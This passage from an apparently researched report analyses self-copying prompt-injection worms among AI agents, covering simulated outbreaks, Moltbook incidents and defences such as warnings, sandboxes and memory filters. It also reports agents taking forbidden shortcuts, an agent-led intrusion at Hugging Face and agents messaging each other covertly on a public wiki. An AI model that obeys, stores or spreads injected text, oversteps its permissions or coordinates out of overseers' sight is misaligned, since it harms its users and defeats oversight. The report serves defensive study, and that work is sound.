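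When a few agents do most of the spreading, an outbreak is more likely to fail at the start, because the first victim is probably not one of them. With the average early R and unevenness the researchers measured, a single infected agent would fail to start a large outbreak about 64% of the time, compared with about 33% if all agents were equally likely to spread the text. All 12 simulated outbreaks took off, but each had three starting files and so three chances to spread. In ten of the outbreaks, a single starting file led to more than half of the infections.

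The three biggest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly, and each had more agents reading its files than any other agent in its run. Well-connected agents like these aren't necessarily easier to infect. Among agents with at least five tasks, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually caught the text. The well-connected ones caught it sooner because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent tasks, and they then had more readers to pass it to.

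Files also let an outbreak continue after the agents involved have stopped spreading it. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. In another, the first assistant to read an infected file ignored the text, but three others read the same file later and were infected. Those three and the agents infected through them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, one chain of infections paused for 23 steps before infecting five more agents.

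Such pauses make it hard to tell when an outbreak is over. They also complicate the recovery rate in the epidemic equations, which counts only cleaned agents. If an owner clears an assistant's memory but leaves the infected menu in a shared folder, the assistant counts as cleaned, but it can be infected again the next time it reads the menu.

### What made the simulated outbreaks easier

The researchers designed the large groups so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily. Between 65% and 80% of agents were within three hops of a starting agent, and at least two separate files could carry the text to any agent. An R above 1 in these groups is therefore weak evidence that R would be above 1 in a real office. The results do show that models can keep an outbreak going when the sharing pattern allows it, and that GPT-5.6 Luna spread the text less widely than the other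 models under the same pattern.

The text could spread more or less easily in real sharing networks than in the simulated ones. The simulated networks lacked very prominent hubs, such as a form that every employee opens, which would probably help the text spread. But many real files go to one person who never asks an assistant to read them. When the researchers pooled results from the four models, neither the number of people in the small groups nor the density of the network predicted how far the text would spread. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the text infected no agents in some groups and every agent in otherwise similar ones, depending on which files the first assistant handled and who read them.

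The attack also used a service run by the attacker. An infected assistant sent each new file to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the hostile text and sent the file back. The assistant had to remember the request and use the service, but it didn't have to reproduce the whole text from memory. This prevented the gradual loss of detail that slowed AgentWorm's chat messages. It also gave the attacker copies of the files, and at least 96% of infected assistants sent at least one. But the arrangement works only while assistants can contact outside services and the attacker's service stays online.

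Without the service, the text spread less well. The researchers tested this version on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the small groups. The text infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%, and infected 21% of all assistants. The definition of infection was stricter in this test, because an assistant's memory also had to hold the instruction to pass the text on. The text again failed to spread mainly because infected assistants left it out of what they wrote, in 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the next two. The researchers didn't run this version in the large groups, so they have no estimate of R for this kind of attack without the service.

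The researchers also tailored the text to each model, which took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, the text was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* treats resistance as raising an attacker's costs without ruling out success. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna support that view, but it is unknown whether it holds for Grok 4.6 and stronger models.

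Every assistant in a group ran the same model, so text tailored to one worked on all of them. In a real office, a menu might pass from a GPT assistant to a Claude assistant, and text that works on the first may fail on the second. The results in the table therefore apply best to a company that gives all its staff the same assistant.

Harmful instructions spread less well than harmless ones on the more resistant models. When the researchers reran the small groups with only security-related goals, such as weakening a firewall or leaking data, the share of infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 47% to 32% for Kimi-K2.6. The shares for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed, at 83% and 91%. An R of 1.3 is close to the epidemic threshold of 1, so a drop like GPT-5.6 Luna's could be enough to push a purely harmful instruction below it. The researchers didn't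 test this in the large groups.

Finally, nobody in the simulations cleaned an infected assistant or deleted a file. The time steps have no fixed length, so they, like AgentWorm's cycles, can't show whether people would have days or minutes to react.

### Outbreaks that nobody starts on purpose

All of these outbreaks began with text that researchers had planted. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes that an outbreak could also begin by accident. It describes three processes. In a "mutation", an agent working on a legitimate task comes up with a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up restricted answers instead of solving a problem. In contagion, other agents read about the shortcut and use it too. In recovery, an agent corrects itself, or people isolate or reset it.

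A very rare mutation can still happen regularly in a large population. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of inventing such a shortcut on each task, three million tasks give a 95% chance of at least one case. Whether the shortcut then spreads depends on R0. For identical agents, Wu and colleagues set R0 equal to the number of times a misbehaving agent hands its work to another, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the shortcut. This is the 1/*p* rule again. Making mutations rarer would give outbreaks fewer chances to start but wouldn't make them smaller.

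Their version also covers mixed populations, which AgentWorm's projection leaves out. It uses a table of how many agents of each type an infected agent of each type would infect, and R0 is the table's largest eigenvalue. If half of all agents always refuse the text and all agents mix evenly, only two or three of an infected agent's five contacts could catch it, so R0 falls by half. R0 falls much less if the susceptible agents mostly talk to each other, for example because one company runs them all.

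Population size doesn't affect the threshold in these models. But Crawley and Tanaka (2026) propose in *Ecology of AI Agents* that agents breaking into computers to run more agents might succeed only above a certain number, because larger groups collaborate better.

Wu and colleagues tested contagion separately from the other part of their account, using 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a forbidden action, such as approving an unsafe software release. Across four models, agents took the action in 0 to 5% of runs when they had a normal task and in 10 to 90% when someone asked for it directly. When they received another agent's half-finished attempt and were told to continue it, they took the action in 40 to 95% of runs. The increase over a direct request was between 5 and 45 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 40% to 85%.

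At an adoption rate of 40%, an outbreak would need more than 2.5 handoffs per infected agent, and at 95% it would need just over one. But these rates come from a test that was unusually favourable to contagion. A model with weakened safeguards wrote the half-finished attempts, and the test presented them to the recipients as their own earlier work. An agent might be more suspicious of a message from a stranger or a note on a shared page.

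The other part was an audit of how researchers run large batches of AI tests. Agents in these tests are supposed to work independently, but in one common set-up Wu and colleagues passed information between two containers meant to be separate. They supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that a path existed, but not that an agent would find it. A second system blocked the same kind of transfer.

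No single agent in either test invented a shortcut, found a path to another agent and passed the shortcut on. Wu and colleagues say they haven't observed an outbreak, and they give no measured contact rate, recovery rate or R0. Their tests of normal behaviour are also too small to show how rare mutations are. A model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still do harm in almost 14% of such tasks over the long run.

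A lack of harm does not show that an agent has recovered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm in any of 60 runs in which it received only part of a half-finished attempt. But it ran out of time in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38, so we have no sign that it recognised and corrected the problem. An agent that stalls might later pass the unfinished work to another agent.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) comes closer to measuring spread from start to finish, by fitting an epidemic model to recorded attacks on teams of five agents. It compares teams arranged as a star, a chain and a fully connected group, with 20 runs of each. But the runs last only five rounds, and in a team of five the number of compromised agents can double little more than twice. To estimate R0 for a larger population, Wu and colleagues want experiments that record which agent read which message, what it did next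 and whether it later corrected itself.

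## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed that an injected instruction has spread through a population of real agents. Attempts are common, and strangers have made some deployed agents follow their instructions. But the farthest a text has clearly spread is one step, from the accounts that first posted it to agents that read and repeated it.

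Reports of real cases often mix up attempts, where somebody leaves a text for agents to read, with compromised agents and with onward spread.

### Attempts on Moltbook

The fullest record comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People set up agents, often with OpenClaw, to read and write posts there. Within a week, Fortune (2026) reported fears that injected instructions could spread through the site on a mass scale. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenClaw a "weaponized aerosol".

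In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) published the first count of Moltbook posts containing instructions meant to manipulate AI readers. They found such instructions in 506 of the 19,802 posts they analysed from the site's first 72 hours. That is 2.6%, more than 3,000 times the rate for public web pages. One account wrote 60 of the 506 posts, nearly all identical, asking agents to upvote posts and follow accounts.

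Riegler and Gautam call this kind of manipulation effective, but they counted posts and didn't record whether any agent obeyed one. The site's upvotes don't show whether it works either. Some posts had scores in the hundreds of thousands, but Riegler and Gautam couldn't tell whether the votes came from agents, people manipulating the count, or both.

Later counts vary with what the researchers were looking for. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. The model labelled 18% as harmful, but most of those were only manipulative in tone, appealing to fear or demanding obedience, for example. Explicitly malicious posts, including scams and attempts to steal passwords, made up 1.48%, and a security expert checked them by hand.

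Keane's figure of 10% is higher partly because it includes much role-play and advertising. In Keane's first sample, 65% of the injections told the reader to take on a different identity, 17% were promotional, and only 4% were direct orders to do something, or about one in 280 of all items. Keane also reports that the overall rate fell from 18.85% in the first sample to 10.07% in a larger one, and attributes the fall to a single prolific account. But the first sample had 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%, so the rate may not have fallen.

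Even at the 1.48% rate, an agent that read 100 Moltbook posts a day would see a malicious one most days, so if injected instructions failed to spread there, it wasn't because agents rarely saw them.

People were behind much of this material. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative agents had been told to behave that way, and that spam and cryptocurrency posts later became more common. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. In a chart of daily posts, a burst like that can look like content spreading from agent to agent, even if no agent passes anything on.

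Some of the attempts had a criminal purpose. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that used an emotional story to draw agents to its other posts, which contained instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. Zenity hasn't verified that any agent sent money. Several agents recognised the attack and warned others in the comments.

### Did anything spread?

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared their laboratory results with what had happened on the real Moltbook site, using 1.4 million posts collected up to 18 March 2026. They first removed the roughly half that mentioned a crypto token spammers were promoting. They then used keywords to narrow the remaining 700,000 to about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something from agent to agent.

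The researchers then looked for other posts that shared a link, an unusual name or a run of ten words with one of the 2,000, or that had a similar meaning. They found several groups of posts that looked like outbreaks, but in nearly every group one account or a handful had written most of the posts, and the other accounts stopped posting soon after those did.

The most prominent campaign invited agents to post in a forum called m/askmoltys and to repeat the invitation in their later posts. Seven accounts wrote the great majority of the posts at the same regular pace, so one person probably ran them all. Some unrelated agents complied, but the researchers found no sign that they recruited others.

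The record is consistent with an outbreak below the epidemic threshold, with an R close to zero. If R were 0.2 and the seven accounts recruited 100 agents, those 100 would recruit 20 more, who would recruit four, and the total would stop at about 125. The forum would stay busy for as long as the seven accounts kept posting, then go quiet.

The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a mock religion for agents. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but other agents kept posting briefly after that account slowed down. Agents could also install the religion as an add-on, which replaced their identity file and memory with its own text. But other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts with installation instructions. Crustafarianism was also popular with people online, some of whom may have installed it on their own agents.

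Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably nothing spread successfully on Moltbook, but they describe their search as light. It started from explicit phrases about passing a message on, so it could have missed text that spread by subtler means. It also covered only public posts. Moltbook agents could send each other private messages, and an instruction could be stored in an agent's memory without appearing in a post.

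Moltbook's design and rules may have kept R low. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, agents checked the site every 30 minutes by default, but a new post stayed near the top of the main list for only about five to ten minutes before newer posts pushed it down. An agent that read only the newest posts would therefore have had a one-in-six to one-in-three chance of seeing a given post. Moltbook also suspended accounts for posting duplicates, which would have hindered texts that rely on exact copying. Emails and shared files stay visible for longer, so Moltbook is weak evidence about how an instruction would spread through an office.

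### Researchers' tests on other people's agents

Zenity also tested whether posts could get Moltbook's agents to act. Its researchers published posts linking to a harmless page they controlled, and recorded the visits. In less than a week, the page had more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

This is the largest test on agents that belonged to real users, but how many of them were compromised is debatable. Following a link is a normal part of browsing, and an agent whose owner sent it to a social network may have been doing what its owner wanted. The number of addresses may also differ from the number of agents, because one agent can use several addresses and some of the visitors may have been people. Zenity didn't know how many agents had read the posts, so the test doesn't show how likely an agent was to follow a link after reading one. In Zenity's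 own trials with agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, posts that relied on simple prompt injection mostly failed.

Zenity noticed that other agents had begun to publish variations of its posts. The posts may have been spreading from agent to agent, although agents on Moltbook often imitated one another's popular topics. Confirming a second hop would require evidence that another agent read one of the variations and acted on it.

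The test also suggests that an outbreak on Moltbook would have had fewer potential victims than the 1.5 million agents registered on the site. Zenity concluded that hundreds of agents were active, not tens of thousands, though it calls its count a lower bound.

Headlines about broken or infected agents often describe researchers' tests. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) covers the prototype that Guan and colleagues ran on an isolated network. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email, documents and calendar. These findings show what an attacker could do, but none of them is a case of an attacker hijacking a user's agent.

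### Attacks on users

Criminals have used add-ons for agents to attack the agents' owners. In early 2026, a second Fortune (2026) article reported that attackers had uploaded 14 fake add-ons within days to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The add-ons were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. One reached the marketplace's front page and tricked people into running a command that downloaded malware.

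The victims in that case were people who trusted an add-on, so the attack didn't depend on an agent obeying a stranger's text. But it shows that attackers can get hostile packages into the marketplace and in front of many users, a step the AgentWorm trials left out.

Instruction files in code projects are a more direct route to the agent. Many projects include an AGENTS.md file that tells coding agents how to work on the project. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that a malicious file of this kind had compromised agents by getting them to run malware.

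A file like this can compromise many agents without spreading from one to another, because everyone who downloads the project gets the same file. Epidemiologists call this pattern a common-source outbreak, as when many diners get food poisoning from the same restaurant. The number of victims depends on how many agents open the project, and it stops growing once somebody removes the file. The attack would become a worm only if a compromised agent put the text into another project, where a different agent read and obeyed it.

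The same distinction applies to the seven accounts on Moltbook and to the fake add-ons. A thousand victims of one hostile page would be a serious incident, but they would not be evidence about R unless investigators could show that some of them had received the instruction from other victims.

### Agents that left messages for each other

Agents can also start exchanging messages through the web without an attacker. In May 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems began writing to each other on DSEWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the wiki's history that found about 18,000 of their posts. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 极客公园, reports that the site's administrators were deleting the pages by June, but that the public learned of the episode only when Reuters reported it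 on 4 September. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board. This wasn't a prompt injection attack, because no outside attacker planted the messages, but it shows that agents can communicate through an ordinary web page even if nobody intended them to.

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how so many agents ended up on the same wiki. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have shared its location through a hidden channel, received similar inputs, or found it independently. The explanation matters for estimating R. Agents may have recruited others by telling them to go to the wiki, but 18,000 posts could also have built up without any recruitment if each agent found it by itself.

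Agents also used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion came to light in July 2026. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation in which the research groups METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI said that one of its internal research models was mainly responsible. Again, the intrusion resulted from the agents' own attempts to complete difficult tasks, not from a stranger's text. Hundreds of agents could have read an injected instruction on such a board, a far higher contact rate than the five agents per cycle assumed in AgentWorm's projection.

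| Case | Who started it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| 506 posts on Moltbook (Riegler and Gautam) | Various accounts, one of which wrote 60 posts | Attempts |
| Cryptocurrency theft on Moltbook (Zenity Labs) | An unidentified account | Attempt, with no verified theft |
| m/askmoltys (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Seven accounts, probably under one person's control | Some agents obeyed, no second hop found |
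| Crustafarianism (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Mostly one account | Possible onward spread, perhaps with people's help |
| Links on Moltbook (Zenity Labs) | Researchers | Visits from over 1,000 addresses, possible onward spread |
| Fake add-ons (Fortune) | Criminals | Compromised computers |
| Malicious project file (Fadilpašić) | Attackers | Compromised agents |
| DSEWiki (Wu and colleagues) | The agents themselves | Thousands of messages, but no injection by an outsider |

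### Why a lack of reports proves little

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed its self-copying injections in September, it also had no sign of them in real security incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments. This is useful evidence because OpenAI can monitor a great many agents, but it has no comparable view of agents that run on other companies' models or on their owners' computers.

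The lack of reports is stronger evidence against an outbreak if owners are likely to notice and report an infection. If an outbreak reaches *n* agents, and each owner has a probability *r* of finding the text, recognising it and reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *r* is one in a thousand, an outbreak would go unreported 90% of the time among 100 agents, 37% of the time among 1,000, and almost never among 10,000. If *r* is one in 100,000, an outbreak among 10,000 agents would still go unreported 90% of the time.

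Nobody has measured *r*, but it is probably low. Most people judge an agent by whether it finishes their tasks, which a compromised agent can still do. Few owners are likely to read their agent's memory, and the agent may not warn them either. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains that once a hostile instruction is in the list of tasks an agent checks regularly, the system treats it as the owner's wish. Someone whose grocery order arrives with an unwanted jar of mustard will probably blame the shop or their own forgetfulness.

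Even when an infection does damage, the victim may not learn the cause. Someone who loses money from an account may suspect a stolen password before a sentence in a recipe that their agent read three weeks earlier. An investigator would need records from at least two agents to show that the text also spread, and those agents may belong to different people or companies.

DSEWiki shows how slowly such activity can come to light. The agents wrote on public pages, often under names that referred to OpenAI, and the site's administrators noticed within weeks. But the public did not learn of this until September, after two researchers had searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Messages in private inboxes or company folders would be much harder for outsiders to find.

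The quiet could also be temporary. In August 2026, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* argued that attackers may be collecting targets and waiting until more people connect agents to their email. There is no direct evidence of this, and an attacker who waits risks a rival striking first or a better-trained model resisting the attack. A simpler possibility, which doesn't require attackers to wait, is that R is below 1 because few agents can reach one another today. It could then rise as more people connect their agents.

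Security companies compete to publish the first example of a new kind of attack, and many have been watching OpenClaw and Moltbook closely. A fast, destructive worm like Slammer would be hard to miss, because thousands of owners would have trouble at the same time. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a large and harmful outbreak, but poor evidence against a small one or a worm that only copies itself.

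Checking a random sample of agents would reveal more than waiting for reports. If investigators examined the memory and settings of 3,000 randomly chosen agents and found no recognisable self-copying text, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one agent in a thousand carried any. No one appears to have published such a survey.

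## Which parameters matter most, and which can defenders change?

The encounter rate has the largest effect on how soon a stranger first compromises an agent, and the contact rate has the largest effect on whether the injected instruction then spreads. Defenders have more control over how likely agents are to obey a stranger's text and whether they save it. Some defences of both kinds stopped self-copying instructions almost completely in tests, but few owners seem to use them.

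| Parameter | What it affects | Best available estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter rate | First compromise and spread | 8 per million public web pages (Khodayari and colleagues); 18–55% of files read in simulated outbreaks (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Very high, because agents don't read pages at random |
| Conversion probability | First compromise and spread | 0.6% for commercial models and text found on the web (Khodayari and colleagues); 69–100% for text tailored to the model (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | High, because it depends on the attacker |
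| Persistence | Spread, and how long a first compromise lasts | Close to 100% over 15 time steps (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) and five restarts (Zhang and colleagues) | Low for the agents tested, unknown for others |
| Copying accuracy | Spread | 69% of new files by infected assistants carried the text (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Moderate, with large differences between models |
| Contact rate | Spread | No measurement; Zhang and colleagues assumed five agents per cycle | Very high |
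| Recovery rate | Spread | No measurement; Zhang and colleagues assumed 5% or 50% per cycle | Very high |
| Share of agents on one model | Mostly spread, and whether first compromises come together | 100% in the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, by design | High, because real groups may mix models |

The time to first compromise varies more with the encounter rate than with the conversion probability. Plausible encounter rates run from about 0.125 to 140 injected instructions per million pages, a factor of more than 1,000, while plausible conversion probabilities run from 0.6% to 50%, a factor of about 80. An owner estimating how long an agent will last should therefore first consider what it reads.

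Experiments give at least a rough idea of how often an infection spreads on contact with a particular model, but the number of contacts is still a guess.

### Warning the agents

Of the defences with strong results, the easiest to add is a single paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues put in the identity file of clean agents. It warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. The researchers used the first version they generated.

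With the warning, the texts that called for an action stopped spreading. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the text from its own identity file. The warning therefore lowered the conversion probability and raised the recovery rate.

The researchers then repeated their search for effective texts against warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried more than 150 texts over 15 rounds, and the model revising the texts could read the warned agents' responses. One text was accepted by a first warned agent about 5% of the time, but no text spread beyond that first agent. A text can't spread this way unless it asks agents to copy it, and the warning is about that request.

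Zhang and colleagues got a much weaker result from rules that OpenClaw users had published for their own agents. They tested three sets of rules on four models, with 180 trials for each set. Without any rules, the AgentWorm attack succeeded in 65% of trials. The first set, which gave general advice to be careful with outside content, lowered that to 55%. The second added that web pages, emails and other people's messages are information and never instructions, and the rate was 53%. The third also forbade agents to change their own settings at an outsider's request, and the rate fell to 37%. At 65%, an infected agent has to meet an average of about 1.5 clean agents to infect one. At 37% it has to meet 2.7, which would stop an outbreak only among agents that rarely meet.

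Zhang and colleagues found that agents often read the rule and the injected text in the same file and gave them equal weight. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the more successful warning was also in a file that injected text could reach. The wording may matter more, since none of the three sets of rules mentioned requests to pass something on. The two studies also used different models, and AgentWorm could travel in add-ons, where attacks succeeded 50% of the time even under the strictest rules. Neither study tested the other's wording. Adding the warning to agents in the AgentWorm trials would be an easy way to test which explanation is right.

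A warning might also make agents refuse harmless requests. If a dinner party host asks guests to forward the menu to their partners, a guest's agent might mistake the request for an attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues report no rate for such false alarms.

The highest early R in the simulations with shared documents was 2.1. Warning just over half of the agents would bring that down to 1, if the warning protected them completely and all agents mixed evenly. But the researchers tested the warning only on messages between agents, so its effect on text in a shared document is unknown.

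### Training against self-copying text

A developer may be able to train the same caution into a model. Papadopoulos and colleagues think this has already happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted a similar search without being warned.

CBINEWS reports that OpenAI expects its training against self-copying text to make future models more resistant, but gives no measured effect. The closest evidence is that training against GPT-Red cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures sixfold on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections. Direct injections don't have to spread, so the gain against self-copying text could be larger or smaller.

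CBINEWS also suggests that the training could backfire if models learn to carry out such attacks without people noticing instead of refusing them. It offers no evidence that this has happened. A test would need to check what a trained agent saves and sends, as well as what it tells its user.

### Stopping agents from saving the text

OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that runs an agent's tools in a temporary container. The agent can still edit its settings there, but the edits disappear when the session ends. When Zhang and colleagues turned the sandbox on, AgentWorm never succeeded with any model, route or harmful task. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so a better-worded attack wouldn't get around it.

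However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the text survived a restart, and an agent can also copy text within a single session. In OpenAI's email example, the agent immediately quoted the hostile message in its reply. A sandbox that only discards file changes wouldn't have prevented that.

It would also discard changes the owner wants. A shopping agent that can't save a stranger's request for mustard may also be unable to save a note about its owner's nut allergy, unless its software stores memories in some other way. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much useful work an agent loses in the sandbox.

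Few people seem to have switched on the sandbox. In April 2026, the researchers collected all the OpenClaw settings files they could find on GitHub, and 82 of the 104 were left after they removed duplicates and unreadable files. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted which commands the agent could run. But 51, or 62%, required authentication to connect to the agent. This keeps strangers from taking over the gateway, but doesn't protect an agent from hostile text that it reads while working for its owner.

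The survey can't show how common the sandbox is among all OpenClaw users, because people who publish their settings may be less careful than others. Nearly half of the 104 files were templates, and only 14 came from active deployments. Another 36 were backups of settings people had used, and none had the sandbox on. Even if those 36 backups were a random sample, up to about 10% of such users could have enabled it.

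Many owners start from a template, so the defaults matter. The researchers also examined 393 templates for OpenClaw identity files and found that 55% contained no security instructions. They recommend turning the sandbox on by default and letting owners opt out.

### Filtering what goes into memory

A filter that checks each new memory could block hostile text and still let the agent remember useful things. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a test with a commercial classifier called Jev, which answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. The researchers gave it lists of memories saved by assistants and asked whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user.

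The classifier flagged all 104 lists infected by the main attack and none of 104 lists of ordinary facts about users. The harder cases were 24 lists with legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. With an earlier question about signs of prompt injection in general, the classifier flagged all 24. Asking where the instruction came from reduced the false alarms to four, all about handling data, such as a reminder to archive chat logs every week.

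With only 24 cases, the true rate of false alarms on such lists could be between about 5% and 37%. Owners might accept an occasional question about whether they had asked for something if the rate is near 5%, but they might soon turn the filter off if it is near 37%.

The filter is less effective against false beliefs that contain no instruction. With the earlier question, it flagged only one of five such lists. A false note that the household prefers a certain mustard could therefore get through and affect later orders, but it would be much less likely to spread because it contains no request to copy it.

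The researchers ran the classifier on memories saved in earlier simulations, so they didn't measure how much it would slow a live outbreak. No one developed attacks to get past it, but it caught 12 infected lists that another model had reworded and 11 of 12 lists written in other styles.

OpenAI is more pessimistic about filtering everything an agent reads. It says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one can be as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. In one test, an attack written as an ordinary work email succeeded 50% of the time against ChatGPT. Filtering memory is probably easier, because emails are full of legitimate requests from other people, while an agent's memory should contain few standing instructions from anyone except its owner.

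### Limiting what agents can do

Some restrictions prevent damage but don't stop an attack from spreading. Zhang and colleagues tested restrictions that allowed agents to run only a few harmless commands, or none. These stopped every harmful task, but agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restrictions. They could still do this because editing their settings and sending messages didn't require the command line. An owner who saw no harmful commands might think the agent was clean while it kept infecting others.

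To slow the spread, defenders have to limit what agents write and send. Cross reports outside commentators' advice that companies limit which agents have tools for writing and restrict the tools that send information out. A shopping agent that can read recipes and fill a basket, but can't send email or edit shared files, has almost no way to infect another agent. These limits also make the agent less useful, since someone else has to do tasks such as emailing a menu to guests.

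Limits on outbound connections would also have blocked the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because the attack relied on the attacker's outside service. OpenClaw lets agents contact any public website by default. An owner could instead allow only a list of approved sites, or require confirmation before the agent uploads a file to a new site. An approved list suits an assistant that works with a few company systems, but it would hinder an agent that compares products across the web.

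Blocking the service would probably slow the spread but not stop it. The version of the attack that didn't need the service infected 21% of assistants, compared with 32 to 73% for the main attack under the same strict definition of infection. The comparison is rough because that version ran on a different model and the researchers spent less effort developing it.

### Asking the user

Defenders can also have the agent prepare an action and ask its user before carrying it out. A shopper who checks the basket before paying may notice the mustard and remove it. But they may not notice that the agent has also saved a note to buy mustard every week, so approval works only for actions the user sees.

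Frequent approval requests also take up users' time. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and had switched to a weaker setting. In another report, a user who permanently approved one harmless command had unknowingly approved many others too.

OpenAI tries to ask users for confirmation less often. ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url that looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user what the agent is about to send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says this happens rarely, but doesn't say how many attacks the safeguard misses. Because the safeguard is designed to detect leaks, it might not react to an agent that forwards an injected instruction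 containing no private information.

Google uses a second model for some of its checks. According to Gizmodo, a technology news site, this "User Alignment Critic" checks whether an agent's plan fits what the user wants. The critic receives no third-party content, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly, but this also limits what it can check. If a user asks for the ingredients of a lentil soup and the agent plans to buy mustard, the critic can't check whether the recipe includes mustard because it doesn't have the recipe.

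### Why cleaning memory is not enough

Infected agents seldom clean themselves, so people or other agents have to do it. But clearing an agent's memory doesn't clean the infected files it has already written, such as the dinner menu with the request for mustard.

In one *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulation, a single file kept infecting readers for 41 steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing the memory of the agent that wrote it, right after the file was written, would not have prevented any of the 14 infections the file caused directly.

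If agents share files, even resetting them all at once could fail, because one infected file would be enough to restart the spread. As long as infected files stayed as common as in the simulations, a cleaned assistant would be reinfected after about eight reads at the lowest measured rates and about two at the highest. These figures are calculated, since the simulations didn't include cleaning.

A lasting clean-up would therefore also have to deal with the infected files, or protect the agents before they read those files again. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that a warning like theirs could work as a vaccine, which would let owners clean agents a few at a time. Finding the infected files is more work, because agents wrote between 441 and 658 files in each 30-agent simulation. Most infected files also contained something that people needed.

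*Share-Borne AI Virus* proposes checking the most widely shared files first, because a few agents and files caused much of the spread. The researchers haven't tested this, and they identified the most important files only after the outbreaks had ended. A company could still get some of the benefit by checking files before sending them to all staff.

### Would a mix of models slow the spread?

A mix of models should slow the spread if some of them refuse the text. The evidence is indirect, because *Share-Borne AI Virus* used only one model in each group. Even on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one text worked inconsistently depending on which company was running the model.

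Other experiments show that some texts work on several companies' models. The action texts in *Mind Viruses* spread on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and AgentWorm had some success on models from five other developers. Using several developers' models therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them will resist.

If half the agents in a group refused the text and all agents mixed evenly, the early R values in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would fall from 1.3–2.1 to about 0.7–1.1. Most such outbreaks would then die out. AgentWorm's projected R0 would fall only from 28 to 18, because the projection assumes so many contacts.

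Resistant agents may help less when the text travels in shared files. An agent that refuses a message won't forward it, which ends that chain of infection, but if it ignores an infected file, the file can still infect other agents, as happened in one of the simulations.

A mix also gives attackers more models to try. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a particular text, independently of the others. If a company uses one model, there is a 10% chance that all its agents are vulnerable. If it divides them equally between two models, the chance that all are vulnerable falls to 1%, but the chance that at least half are vulnerable rises to 19%. Total failures would be rarer, but small incidents would be more common. Whether this is better depends on how quickly the company can contain a small incident. Replacing some of its agents with a clearly weaker model would probably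 make the company less safe overall.

### When attackers adapt

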